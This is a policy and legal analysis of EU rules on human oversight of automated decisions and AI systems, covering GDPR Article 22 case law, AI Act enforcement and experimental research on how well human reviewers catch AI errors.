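Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as political opinions.

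The Court of Justice interpreted the rule in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), C-634/21, better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave her her score and described its method in broad terms but refused to disclose the factors behind the score or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

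The judges held that if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never objects.

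Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the outcome depended on the German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The result therefore depends on how people use the output in practice. Suppose a firm scores social media accounts for extremism, and platforms suspend nearly every account with a high score. By the same reasoning, the firm would be taking the decisions, even if an employee at each platform carried out the suspensions. A suspension would also have to affect the user significantly, which is easier to show for a journalist who depends on the account than for someone who rarely posts.

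A high rate of agreement with the software suggests that a review is nominal, but does not prove it. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer overrides 20. If all 20 are wrong, the reviewer has caught two thirds of the errors. A reviewer who overrides 20 decisions at random would catch fewer than one error on average, yet both reviewers agree with the software 98% of the time. The Court did not have to tell such cases apart, because the German court had assumed strong reliance in its question.

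People also need to know how a score was produced before they can argue that someone merely followed it. In a later case, C-203/22, the Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied (Rijo, *Explaining automated decision-making*, 2026). An organisation that relies on trade secrecy must put that claim to the authority or court instead of just refusing to answer. In October 2026, Germany's highest civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket use of the trade secret argument and named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers (Rijo, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, 2026).

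### Uber's automatic deactivations

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and for not informing drivers properly. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and blocked others temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice but appealed.

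The French authority, CNIL, which worked on the case with the AP, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that the decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention" and that blocked drivers could not earn money through the app. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If CNIL has the facts right, that policy is a weak defence, because Article 22 concerns what happened to these drivers.

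The case gives little guidance on how much human review is enough, because the authority found there had been none. It does show that losing an account can be a significant effect. The same reasoning could apply if a platform automatically closed the account of someone who makes a living from political videos.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

EU data protection authorities agreed in 2017 that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The AP gives the most practical explanation of that phrase in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft from March 2025. The draft says reviewers should consider all the relevant information, which may include facts the software does not have. If an organisation leaves them no room to do so, the law may still treat the decision as solely automated.

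In one of the draft's examples, software flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the employee had a dentist's appointment. In another, an intermediary that handles claims for insurers tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Even if those reviewers are well trained and have plenty of time, the instruction largely determines the outcome. A political party could similarly limit oversight of its chatbot by telling reviewers not to block too many persuasive replies.

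The AP also warns that human reviewers have their own biases and may find it hard to defend an impression against a precise score. For example, an interviewer who doubts a candidate's leadership skills may defer to the software if it has rated the candidate 9 based on a cover letter.

The AP published the final version on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. It is guidance for organisations, and the draft stressed that it was not a checklist. The AP has nevertheless pressed the same point with the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, which uses software to select people for closer attention. In an August 2025 letter, the AP required that a selection have significant consequences only after meaningful human intervention (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). According to the Belastingdienst's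 summary, the AP was concerned that this intervention did not always take place, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet demonstrate it. An organisation therefore needs people to carry out reviews and evidence that they did so.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a higher standard in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). The paper calls oversight *effective* only if it tangibly improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, which is easier to achieve. The EDPS states that the paper does not interpret the law, so a deployer whose oversight falls short of this definition has not necessarily broken any rule.

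The EDPS also proposes that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, deployers should treat the system as if it were acting alone and oversee it accordingly. The paper's example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision but often followed the prediction. The proposal is close to the reasoning in SCHUFA, although the EDPS means it as a precaution and the Court was deciding what the law prohibits.

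In another example, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had an external advisory group, but the group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied.

In May 2026 the EDPS turned the paper into a list of controls, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which EU institutions can use to assess themselves. Several of them deal with problems that the AI Act leaves open:

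- a maximum workload per shift, and no other tasks during oversight work
- power to stop the whole system without fear of reprisals
- independent checks by more than one person for high-stakes decisions, with records of how often they disagree
- a record and analysis of every override
- regular audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10%

The checklist sets no number of cases for a reasonable shift, so an institution could meet that item with a very high limit. It also recommends showing reviewers confidence scores, though an institution could still hide the scores until the reviewer has made a first judgement.

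The EDPS adds that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the institution shouldn't put it into use until the design has improved. On this view, the party should not launch the campaign chatbot while it still makes 20 serious errors a day, even though hiring more overseers would help to catch them.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a digital package, separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has already become law. The proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The three existing exceptions would remain, but an organisation could rely on the one for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. That would make it easier to automate decisions about customers. The proposal would not change the meaning of "solely",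 so a token reviewer would still not count.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Article 22 remains in force unchanged until the two institutions adopt a new text.

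### Passenger data and *Ligue des droits humains*

The Court of Justice gave its fullest description of a proper human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), C-817/19. The case concerned the Passenger Name Record Directive, under which airlines send booking data to a unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with criteria set in advance, to find passengers who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged Belgium's law implementing the Directive.

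The Court upheld the Directive, but only on a strict reading. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, individual review found that at least five out of every six people the software had flagged were wrong matches, about the same proportion as in the earlier example of ten suspects in a crowd of 50,000. A unit that approved every match would forward at least five innocent people for each correct match.

A member of staff must therefore review each match individually before the unit passes it on. The unit must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether the match concerns someone who may be involved in such crimes, and for checking that the processing does not discriminate. The criteria should also ensure that different reviewers treat similar cases alike. The unit must keep records so that others can check whether its work is lawful. If the reviewer's result differs from the software's,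 the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's.

The judges also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention and review. They reasoned that the Directive requires criteria to be "determined" beforehand, and that it may be impossible to understand why such a program flagged someone. A reviewer would then have no sound basis for confirming or rejecting the match, and the passenger could not effectively challenge it in court.

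### What carries over to Article 14

The requirement for objective criteria is the most useful part of the judgment for Article 14, because Article 14(4) does not tell overseers when to override an output. A police force could meet the Court's standard by requiring reviewers to compare specified facial features, look for evidence that the person was somewhere else, and record why they confirmed the match. Because the Charter binds police forces, there is a strong argument that they need such criteria whether or not the provider supplies them. The argument is weaker for a political party, which the Charter does not generally bind.

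The duty to review every match does not extend to all high-risk systems, because it came from a directive that expressly requires individual review. Article 14 includes a comparable rule only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a campaign chatbot therefore can't conclude from the judgment that someone must approve all 200,000 replies a day.

The judgment also does not prohibit machine learning in high-risk systems, because the AI Act expressly allows systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Even under the passenger data rules, a provider could argue that a model trained in advance and then left unchanged does not alter its own criteria. The model would still be opaque, which matters more for some outputs than for others. A reviewer can check a face match by comparing two photographs, without knowing how the software reached it. But a reviewer can't check a prediction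 that a passenger may be a terrorist this way, and so needs to know the reasons for it.

Real human involvement takes a decision outside the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, but a high-risk system remains high-risk under the AI Act however good its overseers are. If the overseers approve everything without looking, the deployer may be breaching Article 26 of the AI Act, even though the provider built all the necessary tools and so complied with Article 14. A decision approved this way may also be unlawful under the GDPR if it significantly affects someone and no exception applies.

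### Who enforces the AI Act

National market surveillance authorities enforce the high-risk rules. They can order a system off the market, demand its documentation and, under stricter conditions, demand its source code. Under Article 82, they can also require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights.

Article 74(8) requires each member state to appoint its data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise election systems and biometric systems that the police use. This reduces the danger of political interference with speech, because a minister should not be able to order the authority to investigate an opposition party's chatbot. The protection depends on how independent the authority is in practice.

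Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and for the most widespread or disruptive incidents. If an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights obligations, the market surveillance authority must inform the public bodies that protect those rights.

Article 77 allows bodies that enforce obligations under EU law, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, to obtain the documentation the Act requires if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough to establish a breach, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. An equality body could use this power to find out whether a face-recognition system produces more false matches for one ethnic group. Article 77 protects freedom of expression less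 well, because few national bodies enforce EU obligations concerning expression.

Article 99 sets the maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using a prohibited AI practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaching the main duties of providers or deployers, including human oversight | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

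The higher of the two amounts applies to large companies, and the lower to small ones. Each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined, so a police force that ignores the two-person rule may face no fine. The duties in the middle row include Article 26 but not Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national rules.

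### A protester after a false match

Suppose someone at a demonstration in 2030 throws a bottle. The police search the recordings with a face-recognition system they bought the year before, and it wrongly identifies the thrower as a librarian who was standing elsewhere in the crowd. Two officers confirm the match within four seconds. The police detain the librarian for six hours before another video clears her.

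She could start with Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human made the decision. The police would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, EU or national law can restrict this right, and criminal investigations are an obvious area for such a restriction.

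Even a full explanation would not entitle the librarian to have her case reconsidered, because the AI Act gives individuals no general right to human review. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* reports that the AP's draft guidelines on the GDPR treat an explanation as a means of exercising other rights, including the right to human intervention. Article 86 of the AI Act provides no such follow-up right, so she would need to find one in another law.

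Police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, whose Article 11 contains a rule similar to Article 22 of the GDPR. The police would answer that two officers confirmed the match. She would have to show that their review was a token gesture. Her best evidence would be that it took four seconds, which is easier to prove than automation bias. The system's log should show who verified the result, but she cannot simply demand to see it. She can ask for access to her own data, and if the police refuse, the data protection authority can check on her behalf.

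She can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Anyone who has reason to suspect a breach of the Act may do so, even if they are not personally affected. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a decision. Data protection law is stronger here, because she can go to court if the authority does not deal with her complaint or update her within three months. If her country's data protection authority is also the market surveillance authority, she should cite both laws in one letter.

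A fundamental rights body could investigate whether the same thing had happened to others, and the police might have to report a serious incident. Both steps could improve the system without helping her. To get compensation, she would need to sue under data protection law or national rules on unlawful detention, because the AI Act contains no right to damages. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability.

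### *Yettel Bulgaria* and the right to an explanation

The first questions about Article 86 to reach the Court of Justice come from a dispute over phone bills. Yettel, a Bulgarian telecoms company, sued a customer who had not paid. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic calculation of fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). As of early December 2026, the Court does not appear to have ruled on the case, C-806/24.

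The Sofia court referred 17 questions, published in the Official Journal of the EU as *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025). Several could matter beyond phone bills. The court asked whether courts can demand the source code and algorithm behind an automated decision, and whether the decision is subject to human review by a judge. It also asked whether lawyers or senior judicial officers with high ethical standards must be involved when a company uses automated decisions in consumer contracts.

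A ruling is unlikely to settle much about Article 14. Annex III does not list calculating phone bills, and software that only applies fixed tariffs may not be an AI system at all. The Court could therefore answer only that Article 86 does not apply. If it went further, its answer on source code would be the most useful to the librarian, because a judge who can examine the system can better test the police's account of it. A judge's review would still come after the detention, which Article 14 is meant to help the officers avoid.

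### A voter with no decision to challenge

A voter misled by a party's chatbot has fewer options than the librarian. If the chatbot gives the wrong deadline for postal votes and the voter's ballot arrives too late, neither Article 86 of the AI Act nor Article 22 of the GDPR is likely to help, because the chatbot made no decision about the voter. The voter can complain under Article 85, and the authority can investigate whether the party had enough overseers and whether they could stop the chatbot. If it finds a breach, it can impose a fine or require changes before the next election, but it cannot restore the lost vote.

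## How well people catch AI errors

Article 14 of the AI Act relies on overseers noticing when a high-risk system goes wrong. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, found in a test that professionals generally did not correct an AI system after learning that it discriminated.

### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much to pay back from a small loan that had tripled in value. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of software: a "fair" kind that ignored gender and nationality, and a "generic"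 kind that took them into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each of the 1,411 professionals then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each applicant and its reasons. The researchers also told them whether relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

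The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic, discriminatory AI as the fair one. They favoured women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic one. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove their nationality bias.

The professionals often overrode the software, however. They picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two points apart, according to the conference version of the research (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to reject a machine's advice, and say they did not observe automation bias. But the software's preferences still shifted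 the outcome, so a deployer can't assume that overseers prevent discrimination just because they often override the system.

The professionals in the experiment had a financial incentive to follow the discriminatory software. They earned more if their chosen applicant performed well, and that software predicted performance with over 91% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair version. Real employers face similar incentives, though discrimination law forbids acting on them. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The experiment did not test whether people can discover a bias that nobody has told them about, which is probably harder.

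### Earlier research

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that a human reviewer can make a flawed system look legitimate, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of fixing the system. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using it and show that the planned oversight works.

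The Joint Research Centre's results support Green's first point. Other recent experiments suggest that point is too sweeping, since the same people can do much better or worse depending on what they see on screen. This strengthens the case for testing oversight in advance, because nobody can tell from a written policy what reviewers will see on screen.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on *selective adherence*, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in an experiment with 904 people, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find it among 1,345 civil servants, and suggested that a recent scandal over discriminatory childcare benefit checks had made officials more alert. None of the three experiments showed automation bias, the tendency Article 14 singles out. Automation bias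 may therefore be absent in some settings, and it is not the only bias to worry about.

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues recount in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). This is a demanding comparison, since a person with AI can outperform an unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone. Combinations were more likely to succeed when people were better at the task than the AI. This is probably rarer now, because most of the experiments used AI much weaker than today's.

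### Over-reliance on AI-written text

An overseer of the campaign chatbot has to find errors in fluent text. Doctors who check AI-drafted messages to patients have a similar task. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors did not adequately correct the errors. The sample was small and came from one hospital system, but the doctors were working in their own field.

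Journalists miss errors too. *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025) examined short news videos that student and professional journalists made with AI. Eleven of the 15 major problems in the videos came from the AI, and four came from the journalists. These counts cover only problems that remained in the videos, so they do not measure how many errors the journalists caught.

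The experiment closest to speech concerns reporting illegal posts under the Digital Services Act. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people in Germany to find the illegal posts in a simulated feed and choose the provision of German law each one broke. One group worked without AI. A second saw a single recommended provision with a short justification, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In both AI groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

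In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested a similar idea at Google DeepMind. People checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model, with different kinds of help from a fact-checking AI. The figures below cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checking AI had low confidence.

| Task | Help shown | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
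|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying illegal posts | One recommendation | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Classifying illegal posts | Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Checking facts | None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Checking facts | Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

When the AI gave a single recommendation and it was wrong, fewer than half of the participants chose the right provision. Plausible mistakes, such as recommending the law on incitement for a post that was hate speech, misled participants the most. Showing arguments for and against helped a lot, even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger arguments. It also slowed participants down, raising the median decision time from 204 to 236 seconds when the AI was right.

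If the table's figures are accurate and the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven, people make more correct decisions overall with arguments for and against than with a single recommendation. When the AI is wrong less often, a single recommendation leads to slightly more correct decisions, although its small advantage in cases where the AI was right could be due to chance.

In the fact-checking experiment, quotations from websites made people more accurate when the AI was right and did not make them less accurate when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than they were with no help when it was wrong. Providers often add explanations to meet the requirement that overseers can interpret the output, but these explanations may mainly make wrong answers more convincing.

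Showing people that an AI's assessments agree can have the same effect. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that looked at photographs and specifications. Some participants could see whether the photo and specification assessments agreed. Agreement made them more likely to follow the AI, although the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Disagreement did not change their decisions. A moderation tool that shows matching ticks for "text check" and "image check" could mislead reviewers in the same way.

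When AI suggestions help people less on questions the AI gets wrong, the difference is not always due to over-reliance. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper treats this gap as a sign of over-reliance. But people were no less accurate on the second group of questions with the suggestions than without them, so the gap may show only that good suggestions help more than bad ones.

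### Checking first, deciding first and training

Giving people a way to check the AI does not ensure that they check it well. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but participants still relied too much on the AI. Some checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. Participants also agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm manner, specifically when it was wrong. This matters for campaign chatbots, which parties will probably want to sound friendly.

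A more direct remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. A deployer that chooses software based on what its staff like could therefore end up with a less effective design.

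Training has a weaker record. Teaching people which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong "has not fully succeeded", according to Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*. They found that patterns of failure exist, but that successful teaching depends on better automatic methods for discovering them. Providers therefore need to find a system's weaknesses before overseers can be taught to watch for them.

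Working with a good AI assistant does not necessarily teach people to do the task without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they discussed possible misinformation with a chatbot, and found no lasting improvement in their ability to detect misinformation on their own.

Practice at the task looks more promising. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one, when the participant pool was more experienced. By then, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were working alone. A control panel that helps new overseers could therefore make the same people less accurate a few months later, so a deployer should not assume that one successful test is enough.

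### Wrong overrides

A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting a correct output. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. Participants with AI earned no more than those without it, because they so often ignored its advice. With the discriminatory version, though, the most profitable choice was unlawful.

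Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and the Court of Justice similarly requires objective criteria for reviewing passenger data. The experiment did not test whether clearer guidance would help.

Another approach is to send people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the AI. Across all 1,918 sentences, Jain and colleagues' AI was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the people. On the 280 sentences where the AI had low confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of unaided people. When people decided these 280 with the help of quotations and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

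Under this form of oversight, nobody would have reviewed the 1,638 sentences about which the AI was confident. By these figures, those sentences contained about 125 of its roughly 236 errors. The overseer of a campaign chatbot would therefore still need to review a random sample of the conversations that the software classifies as safe.

### Reviewers' own prejudice

Some overrides reflect the reviewer's own preferences. Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals in advance which kinds of applicant they preferred. Italians tended to prefer Italians, and Germans to prefer Germans. These preferences influenced their choices to the same extent with a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or none, so using a fair AI did not reduce the reviewers' own bias.

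The software can also lead reviewers to make prejudiced choices they would not otherwise make. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people repeatedly chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, but their names and affiliations signalled their race. When the simulated AI favoured one race, participants' choices shifted in the same direction.

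In that experiment, bias fell by a modest 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, a disputed test for unconscious bias. Gaudeul and colleagues propose monitoring final decisions and reviewing overrides for bias, though they did not test this. Their approach seems more reliable because it doesn't depend on people recognising their own prejudices.

### Too little time

When someone does not respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can issue a *default judgment* in favour of the company that sued. In Los Angeles, trained court staff first have to check more than a dozen legal requirements in about 55 pages of documents. They have an average of four minutes per case (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026).

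The researchers re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a judgment. In 4% of them, the court should have refused, for example because the debt was too old. Of 92 randomly selected requests, six had defects serious enough to require refusal, and the court had rejected none of those six.

Law students working without AI, who had up to ten minutes per case, did better and rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. Time was probably not the only reason, because the students also had a checklist and had just completed 80 minutes of training. But the court figures still give reason for concern about the campaign chatbot, whose overseers also have four minutes per alert. That may be enough to check one reply against an official list of polling stations, but not to check a claim about a rival's 90-page manifesto.

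Content moderators work much faster. In *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), 25 professional Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts each, taking about 18 seconds per post. Highlighting the words that broke a rule and labelling the target and type of abuse saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, which is roughly 95 extra posts over six hours. Accuracy did not change, even when the highlights were wrong. Showing the general rule that a post had supposedly broken saved no time, and most moderators looked at it only when in doubt.

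A 7.4% time saving is useful to a platform, but it is too small to make an 18-second review careful. The number of reviewers matters more. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulated a system in which AI selects posts for people to review. In the simulation, about 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce users' exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly and how well moderators judge posts.

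None of these experiments shows how someone performs after months of reviewing abuse. The law students' session lasted four hours, including training. Experiments like these probably overstate how well reviewers perform at the end of a hard week.

### Missing information

Reviewers can't correct an error without the facts that would reveal it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people claims to check, along with an AI's verdict and its level of certainty. Participants could open the two documents behind the verdict on the same screen. They rated these documents the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether or not they also saw an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation.

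In an earlier experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened links to sources only 22–28% of the time. A moderator probably won't search for the politician's speech behind the nurse's post, so the platform should show the speech beside the post.

Even then, reviewers may not know which sources to believe. Warren and colleagues removed the sources' names, and participants tried to guess how reliable each one was. Reviewers also need to learn afterwards whether they were right, and the hiring and lending professionals complained that they received no such feedback. A party running a campaign chatbot could fairly easily give reviewers this feedback on voting dates, but doing so would be much harder for disputed claims about a rival.

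### Blame without control

Sometimes the reviewer is mainly there to take responsibility. In *Liable, but not in Control?*, Ben Wagner (2019) uses the term *quasi-automation* for otherwise automated systems in which a person rubber-stamps the decisions, and names content moderation as an example. In *Humans in the loop*, Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025) ask what options, data and time such people have, and how much liability they carry. A moderator with 18 seconds and two buttons has little real control over a decision, even if it is logged under their name.

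Holding reviewers accountable can reduce errors if they are able to check the AI's output. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated flight task, who could check other instruments, made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Threatening to discipline a moderator who has no time to check anything is more likely to encourage whichever decision is easiest to defend than to reduce errors, and for a doubtful post that decision may be removal. The experiments described here do not test that situation.

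### When review helped

In one of the clearest successes, also from the Los Angeles project, Worledge and colleagues gave half of their 66 law students an AI assistant that judged each legal requirement and quoted the relevant lines of the case documents. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 26% faster than the others. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that unaided students would have avoided.

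The assistant helped the students, but they were only slightly more accurate with it than it was alone. Students using the assistant were right about the date of the last payment 88% of the time, compared with 87% for the assistant alone. The differences for the other requirements were similarly small, and not statistically significant. If the court had started with the software, adding a human reviewer would have improved accuracy only slightly.

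Recruiters made a larger difference in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). On a measure of gender fairness where higher is fairer, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. After recruiters reviewed them, the score rose to 0.791. Recruiters who searched without AI scored 0.813, so the review closed most of the gap. The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then continued searching on their own.

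In these successful cases, people could compare the AI's output with something outside it, such as a court document, a quotation from a website or their own search for candidates. The law students started from a single answer, but its explanation quoted the lines they needed to check it. The successful reviewers were not always experts. Jain and colleagues recruited people online for general competence and did not test their ability to check facts, whereas Biro and colleagues' doctors were checking messages in their own profession.

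### From hiring and medicine to speech

The findings on over-reliance probably transfer best to other settings. Sekwenz and colleagues observed it with posts that might break the law, and it also appeared among journalists in the newsroom study. A party that oversees a chatbot, or a platform that handles complaints, has good reason to expect over-reliance too.

Correctness is much less clear for decisions about speech than for a dose in a doctor's reply or a date in a court document. Whether a post is hate speech depends on context and on how someone reads the rule. Even the Snapchat moderators, who were experienced professionals, matched the reference answers only 73% to 92% of the time without help, and Calabrese and colleagues caution that non-professional annotators provided those answers. Laux and Ruschemeier expect automation bias to be hard to prove, partly because people don't agree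 on the correct decisions about speech.

Choosing the right legal category also doesn't determine what to do about a post. When the AI in Sekwenz and colleagues' study suggested an overly broad provision, 82% of participants who saw a single recommendation chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 92% of those who saw arguments for and against. The difference could be due to chance, and removal was not necessarily excessive, since the posts were illegal. But showing arguments for and against helped people classify posts without making them more restrained, which matters because proportionality is central to the Charter's test for limiting expression.

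The experiments also contained far more errors than most reviewers would see. The AI was wrong about half of the illegal posts in Sekwenz and colleagues' study, and 22% of the doctors' drafts contained errors. In the campaign chatbot example, only one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious error. People tend to miss things more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for an object missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of a chatbot or filter that usually works would therefore probably catch a smaller share of its errors than people did in these experiments.

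Political loyalty is the least explored problem. A recruiter may prefer applicants from the same country, but a party employee wants the party to win, and moderators have political opinions too. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) offers some hope. Volunteers wrote notes correcting misleading posts and revised them after feedback from an AI, and 1,354 other people rated both versions. Notes improved when the writers engaged with arguments against their own view. But these writers were not trying to win a campaign. Only an experiment with party employees could show whether they correct falsehoods that help their party as readily as those that hurt it.

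## How to test whether oversight works

Reviewers' performance depends heavily on their screen, their workload and the kind of error, so a political party can't learn from other people's experiments whether its own overseers catch its chatbot's mistakes. It has to test them. Article 14 of the AI Act prescribes no test, and the European standard, which has a clause on testing for automation bias, is still a draft.

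### Checklists and empirical tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance with Article 14. With a checklist, an auditor might ask whether the overseers have been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period, and researchers record whether they notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override the outputs they should.

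A checklist takes little effort and can prove that something is missing, such as a stop button for the chatbot. Documentation can also expose poor organisation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a template for documenting who oversees what. Using it on a hiring system revealed a risk that neither of the two designated overseers would take responsibility. But a party with two overseers for 400 alerts a day could still tick all three boxes, so a completed checklist doesn't show that anyone catches errors.

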